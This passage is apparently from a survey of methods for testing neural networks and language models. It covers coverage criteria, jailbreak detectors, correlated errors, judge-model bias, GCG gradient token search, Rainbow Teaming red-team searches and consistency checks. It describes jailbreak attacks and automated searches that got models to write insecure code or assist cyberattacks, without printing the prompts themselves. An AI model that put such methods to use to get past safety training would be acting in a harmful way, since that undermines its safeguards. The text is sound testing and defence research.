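Zhou and colleagues report much better results for a different task involving jailbreaks, which are queries designed to get a model past its training to refuse harmful requests. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak queries. In the models' attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2% of its starting value, and the jailbreak queries raised it by 15.2%.

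They then trained a small classifier on 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 jailbreak queries to detect jailbreaks. Its only input is the number of active neurons in the attention layer of each block, one of the repeated units that make up a transformer. For the smallest model, OPT-125M, that is twelve numbers. Across six test sets, including three collections of jailbreak queries from other sources, the classifier's average accuracy was 95.23% for OPT-125M, 93.92% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 91.69% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The mean of these three is the 93.61% reported in the abstract. On Llama-2, the best of the other detectors they tried reached 76.80%.

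This is a good result for a detector, but four of the six test sets contained only jailbreak queries, and most real queries are ordinary. The Llama-2 version wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary queries in its main test set. At that rate, if one query in a thousand were a jailbreak attempt, it would raise about 44 false alarms for every attempt. The Pythia version flagged nearly 18% of a separate set of ordinary questions.

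The classifier recognises jailbreak queries, which is different from finding errors. It learned from labelled queries, so people had already supplied the test oracle. It can recognise more queries like the ones it was trained on, but it doesn't produce new queries or check the model's answers. It would flag a jailbreak query that the model safely refused and pass an ordinary arithmetic question that the model got wrong. It also doesn't measure coverage in the usual sense, because it uses the neurons active on one query at a time instead of scoring a whole set of tests.

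The differences in coverage may also have little to do with safety. OPT-125M and Pythia had no safety training, yet jailbreak queries raised their coverage too, and the gap between jailbreak queries and paraphrases was largest on Pythia (24.1% against 4.8%). Zhou and colleagues note that jailbreak queries often use unusual templates and instructions. Neurons may be responding to text that looks different, which would also explain why the two studies got different results. Ren and colleagues compared errors with noise made by the same kind of small edits, and most of the difference in coverage disappeared. Zhou and colleagues compared jailbreak queries with paraphrases of ordinary questions, which differ from the jailbreak queries in both subject and form.

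### Learned features as units of coverage

Wei and colleagues tried to design coverage criteria that respond only to what a safety tester cares about. They ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and found the 64 main directions in which its internal activations varied. Their criteria measure how many of these directions, or combinations of them, a test set activates. They compared six such criteria with five older ones (neuron coverage, two top-k measures, NLC and one based on TensorFuzz) on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table averages the results on one benchmark of harmful prompts.

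| Prompts added to the test set | Rise in the older criteria | Rise in the direction-based criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases of harmful prompts | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.6% | 7.7% |

The older criteria suit safety testing poorly, because harmless prompts raised them more than twice as much as further harmful prompts did, presumably by covering new subjects. Harmless prompts and paraphrases raised the new criteria very little, partly because Wei and colleagues derived the directions from harmful prompts, which they took from the same benchmark as the test prompts. A kind of harm that the 100 prompts didn't include might not raise the score at all. Successful jailbreak prompts raised the score by only about two points more than other harmful prompts did, so the criteria detect a prompt's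 subject much better than whether the model fails on it.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly benchmarks activate features from sparse autoencoders, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are the features, and another language model can often give each one a readable label, such as "Historical date and time period formatting".

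For one of them, a suite of ten benchmarks completely missed 314 entries (about 1%), including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". One of the best-covered entries was for discussions of English Premier League football. A tester can act on a gap like the first by writing questions about regulation, but can't tell what to write from the fact that neuron 4,017 has never been active.

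The method also finds topics on which a model does badly, by averaging its benchmark scores with more weight on questions that strongly activate an entry. Weak areas for the same model included cooking times and politely refusing inappropriate requests. The scores come from the benchmarks' own answers, so this organises known failures instead of finding new ones. A low score may also mean only that the questions on that topic were harder.

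Any such measure can cover only the features the autoencoder has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that autoencoders recover a concept less reliably if it is absent or very rare in their training data. A test set could therefore score well and still miss unusual subjects, which ordinary benchmarks are also most likely to leave out.

*LeCov* (2024) combines coverage of attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty, and reports that this helps prioritise tests and guide the search for them. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses coverage of sparse-autoencoder features to generate more varied data, not to look for errors. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) guides its search by the activity of safety-related neurons instead of overall coverage.

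## Why did the approach stall on large models, and what is used instead?

Unlike the image classifiers of 2017, large language models take text as input and usually give free-form answers. They are also far larger, and the companies that build them may keep the weights private. Any of these differences could help explain why coverage and differential testing have achieved so little on language models, and experiments rarely separate them. None can be the whole explanation, because coverage was already a poor guide to errors on small image networks, where testers had the weights, a fixed set of answers, and inputs they could change by tiny amounts.

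### Text has no small steps

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change a picture a little at a time. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Gradient ascent could change those numbers slightly too, but the result would hardly ever match another row of the table. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1, 0) and the gradient of the score that the search maximizes is (1, 2). Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.1, 0.2). If no token has that embedding, no text would produce that input.

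The search therefore has to jump from token to token. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, considers a search that may change 25 tokens in a text, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to choose from. That allows about 10^125 different texts.

DLFuzz's rule that a tiny change to the input shouldn't alter the answer also becomes unreliable for text, because even the smallest possible change, a single token, can reverse the meaning.

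Text is discrete. How much this hampers testing is debatable, and researchers have since found ways to use gradients to choose between tokens.

### Two different answers can both be right

Disagreements between image classifiers are easy to recognise because the models output different labels, such as "car" and "face". Two language models that summarise the same article will almost never choose the same words, even when both summaries are good, so a tester who treated every difference in wording as a sign of error would flag nearly every input.

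One option is to have another language model judge whether an answer is correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such judges are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once without the options. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

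Every judge gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers were more like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but was still statistically significant for all nine judges.

These figures measure a weakness in one remedy, not how much free-form answers hinder differential testing. A tester can also avoid the problem by asking only questions with short answers. Goel and colleagues, for example, limited their similarity measure to multiple-choice questions because methods for evaluating free text are still developing. But such questions leave out most of what people use language models for.

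### Neurons with several meanings, rising costs and closed weights

In Pei and colleagues' clown example, each neuron detects one thing, such as a nose or the colour red. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated features. Suppose one neuron responds to legal language, cooking instructions and closing brackets. A test set of only contracts would activate it, so it would count towards neuron coverage even though no test contained a recipe or code.

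This argument is plausible, but the evidence that it helps explain the stall is indirect. Wei and colleagues found that direction-based criteria separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better than neuron-based criteria did, but this was partly because of how they chose the directions. Neurons in image networks can also respond to several features, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

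Memory use and running time are easier to measure. For a layer of 4,096 units, NLC tracks about 16.8 million covariance entries, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Thirty-two such layers need about 2.1 gigabytes, which is manageable for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. But a layer four times as wide has 268 million entries, which take up more than a gigabyte. Guo and colleagues had already found that DLFuzz was slower than DeepXplore on their largest image network.

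The computation required can explain why testers avoid the elaborate criteria, but not why plain neuron coverage, which adds almost no computation, barely distinguished errors from harmless noise in experiments by Ren and colleagues.

Closed weights keep outsiders from using these tools, because coverage needs a model's activations and DeepXplore needs gradients from every model it compares. Ren and colleagues could study only open models for this reason. But companies can run the tools on their own models, and coverage has achieved little on the open models researchers have tried, so access to closed models would not obviously help.

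### Models that make the same mistakes

Differential testing can't detect an error that every model makes, even with better gradients or more computing power. Pei and colleagues expected such errors to be rare, but researchers have since measured how often language models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

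| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2 (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. But differential testing misses these shared errors regardless of their cause, because it only detects disagreement.

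A tester also misses more errors when the models fail on the same questions more often. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 13. Comparing the models would reveal an error on 347 of the 360 questions that at least one got wrong. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 120 questions and, as on HELM, choose the same wrong option on 60% of them. At least one model is then wrong on 280 questions, and the comparison misses 72 of those, about a quarter.

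Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity, called CAPA, combines both effects:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

$c_{obs}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{exp}$ is the same probability for independent models with the same accuracies. In the second example, the models agree on 720 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.792. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.653. CAPA is therefore 0.40, compared with 0 for the independent pair. Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of only its chosen answer, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers don't count as fully disagreeing when they choose different ones.

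"Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to avoid the trend.

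Kim and colleagues found the same trend. They estimated that on HELM, when two models from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company added only about two percentage points, so a tester gains little by choosing models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

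Part of the trend could come from faulty questions. If a benchmark marks the wrong option as correct, two models that both choose the right answer will agree and both count as wrong. Faulty questions would make up a larger share of strong models' recorded errors than of weak models'. This might raise the agreement between strong models even if their real mistakes were no more alike than those of weak models.

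*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The average was still 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between people's errors.

Forecasting errors overstate shared mistakes because they measure the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If three forecasters each give a 70% chance to an event that then doesn't happen, their errors are identical, even if none of them reasoned badly. This also applies to people, so comparing against them accounts for some of the effect. But the human range comes from earlier work, and the size of the difference between the groups may depend on the questions each answered.

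*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests agreement among many models more directly. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In the Colombian results, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed together on at most 1.6%. Comparing their answers would therefore flag nearly every question on which any model had erred. The main weakness of differential testing with so many models is that it would not show which ones were wrong, and many of the flagged questions would be ones that the model under test had answered correctly.

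Treating the majority's answer as correct, as Pei and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this. Retraining the best model in the Colombian study on the majority's answers would often teach it new mistakes.

Of the proposed causes, the overlap between models' errors is the best measured, but none of these studies used a search to generate questions, so its effect on the tools is still an inference. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which models disagree, and models that fail together on ordinary exam questions might still disagree on altered ones. Its experiment on nearly identical networks suggests that the search gets slower as models become more alike. Even a successful search would miss the errors that the models still shared.

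### Using gradients to choose tokens

Newer methods work around some of these obstacles. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens instead of moving the input directly. *ADAPT* (2026) describes how it does this. Looking up a token in the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. These entries roughly rank the replacements by how much each would improve the score.

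Suppose the search is replacing "good" in the earlier example, where the gradient is (1, 2). Moving to "great", with the embedding (1.2, 0.3), should raise the score by 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. Moving to "poor", at (−1, 0.5), should lower it by 1, and moving to "seven", at (0, 2), should raise it by 3. The estimate for "seven" is less reliable than the one for "great" because "seven" is much farther from "good", and a gradient describes the slope only near the current point. GCG therefore uses the estimates to make a shortlist, runs the model on a random selection of candidates from it, and continues from the best one.

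*ADAPT* uses this kind of search to find text that strongly activates a chosen learned feature inside a language model. DeepXplore's coverage term serves the same purpose, but for a neuron.

The search can produce strange inputs, as it did with images. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) applies GCG to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It searches for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a given prompt. Many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical, and some tokens received extreme scores whether the prompt asked for something positive or negative. A high score for nonsense is a fault in a reward model, but it may matter little in practice because a trained language model would rarely write such a response.

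It's also unclear how much the gradients contribute. *May I have your Attention?* compares GCG with a greedy search that picks its replacements without gradients. GCG did not perform significantly better when both used the same starting text and the same number of steps and candidates. Trying many candidates and keeping the best may account for most of GCG's success. The result comes from one kind of attack, so gradients could still help on other tasks, but a tester can't assume that they do.

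### An archive of behaviours instead of neurons

Another approach keeps the fuzzer's corpus and replaces neuron coverage with categories that people can read. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, store test prompts in a grid that they call an archive. Each cell stands for one combination of categories and holds one prompt. In their question-answering experiment, the categories were the topic, the question word (such as "who" or "when") and the length of the question. They looked for trivia questions that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would get wrong. The search repeats the following steps:

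1. It picks a question from the archive at random and chooses another cell to fill, favouring cells whose current questions work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the question to fit the new cell, for example by changing its topic and making it shorter.
3. The search drops the new question if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Llama 2 7B answers the question. So does the 70-billion-parameter version, which serves as the test oracle.
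5. A judge model compares the two answers to decide how well the question exposes an error. The better of the new question and the cell's current one stays in the archive.

Unlike AFL, Rainbow Teaming also keeps an input that covers nothing new if it does better than the current one in its cell, so the search can keep improving after every cell is filled. An empty cell shows testers exactly which kind of input is missing, such as a short "when" question about music.

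Samvelyan and colleagues compared the search with a version that wrote every question from scratch. The full search filled 97% of the cells, against 90% for the simpler version. Its questions scored 0.91 for how well they exposed errors, against 0.79, and were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.50 against 0.60.

The experiment shows that rewriting earlier questions helps, especially with short questions, but it doesn't show how much the categories help, because both versions used the same grid. The coverage figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the search assigns each question to a cell before the language model writes it and doesn't check the result with a classifier. A question meant for the history cells might therefore be about geography.

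The oracle again misses errors when both Llama models give the same wrong answer, which is especially likely for two models from one company. If only the larger model is wrong, the oracle may count a correct answer from the smaller one as an error. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for prompts that led four models to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. An automatic checker classified every prompt as successful, but a human expert agreed for only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model.

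The safety experiments measured the trade-off between failures and variety that neuron coverage was meant to improve. Without the step that drops similar prompts, 99% of prompts led the model to give an unsafe answer. Adding the step lowered that share to 92%, but it also lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.79 to 0.42. This similarity score compares the prompts with each other, unlike DeepXplore's "diversity", so it measures variety much better.

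Samvelyan and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. On 300 held-out prompts from the earlier searches, the share of unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. However, a new search that could adapt to the retrained model still succeeded with 39% of its prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) develops the archive method further.

### Consistency rules for systems that nobody can grade

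The third approach needs neither a second model nor a judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to test systems that are better than any human who might mark their answers. They check rules of the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

where $f$ is the model, $P$ is a relation between inputs and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If $P$ holds and the model's answers break $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri and colleagues describe this as a form of metamorphic testing.

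Chess provides unusually strict rules for testing an engine. Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board has no meaning, so rotating a position can't change who is winning. Swapping the two sides' pieces shouldn't matter either. A position's value should stay the same after a player's only legal move, and roughly the same after the move the engine rates best. Rules like these avoid the problem of valid inputs, because a rotated board without pawns is exactly equivalent to the original.

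Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). On 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one real master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder, and its estimate of the player's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

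They then replaced the random positions with an evolutionary search, which works much like a fuzzer. It starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those whose rating changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees, and combines and mutates them for up to 20 generations. A mutation can, for example, move a piece or swap one type of piece for another on both sides. Both methods tested 50,000 positions, and Leela examined 1,600 possible continuations before rating each one. The table shows the share of positions whose rating changed by more than each listed amount.

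| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Evolutionary, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Evolutionary, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Evolutionary, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The evolutionary search found fewer small inconsistencies than random search but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many, based on the first run. The largest failures are rare, so this means about 45 positions instead of 5. The guidance clearly works, and the three runs agree well. Unlike neuron coverage, the score that guides the search measures the failure itself, so any improvement in it is progress towards a bug.

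The table counts positions rather than distinct weaknesses. A full evolutionary run uses about 20,000 positions, so 50,000 positions allow only two or three full runs unless some stop early. Many of the failures could be variations on a few boards, like the near copies DLFuzz produced.

Stronger engines broke the rules less often, but the improvement was slow. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations, failures on its own recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, another strong engine, both when it used a neural network and when it used a rating formula written by human experts. Checks of this kind therefore work on any system, regardless of its internals.

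Researchers have applied similar rules to language models. A forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to one, for example, and the predicted 100-metre world record shouldn't get slower over time. GPT-4 broke the first rule by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so on 52.6%. On a harder check, based on Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities, the figures were 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about today's systems, but the same checks can be run on newer models.

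Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its failures on the first rule to 2.9% but raised its failures on paraphrased questions from 12.5% to 17.3%, so passing one check doesn't imply passing another. A model can also pass the first rule while being wrong, for example by giving a 90% chance to something impossible and 10% to its opposite.

In one experiment, Fluri and colleagues used the internals of a small transformer that predicted whether legal cases involved human rights violations. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model's last attention layer gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped. Only 7% flipped in the other direction, so the model leaned towards finding violations. Looking inside a transformer can therefore help a tester choose what to change,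 even if counting its active neurons doesn't.

### What survives, and where the original tools still fit

Much of the 2017 to 2019 work remains in these methods. Rainbow Teaming mutates inputs from a corpus and has a rule for which ones to keep, and its trivia experiment is a form of differential testing with a stronger model as the reference. GCG takes gradients with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. The chess experiments rely on metamorphic relations. Neuron coverage has mostly disappeared as the guide for the search. Rainbow Teaming instead tries to cover categories that people chose, and the evolutionary chess search uses the size of the inconsistency.

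The original tools still suit image classifiers, driving networks and similar systems when the tester has the weights. Their inputs can be changed gradually, and their outputs are classes or numbers that a program can compare. The tester still has to check that altered images are valid, and gradients or varied image changes will probably find the failures with or without coverage.

They also suit comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of itself. Shared mistakes don't matter here, because the tester only wants to know whether compression changed the model. The comparison can also work for free-form text. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can compare the two versions' probabilities on the same text without judging any answers. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that compares models to find the side effects of quantization.

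Numerical errors are another good target in a network of any size, because recognising them takes no second model, label or judge.
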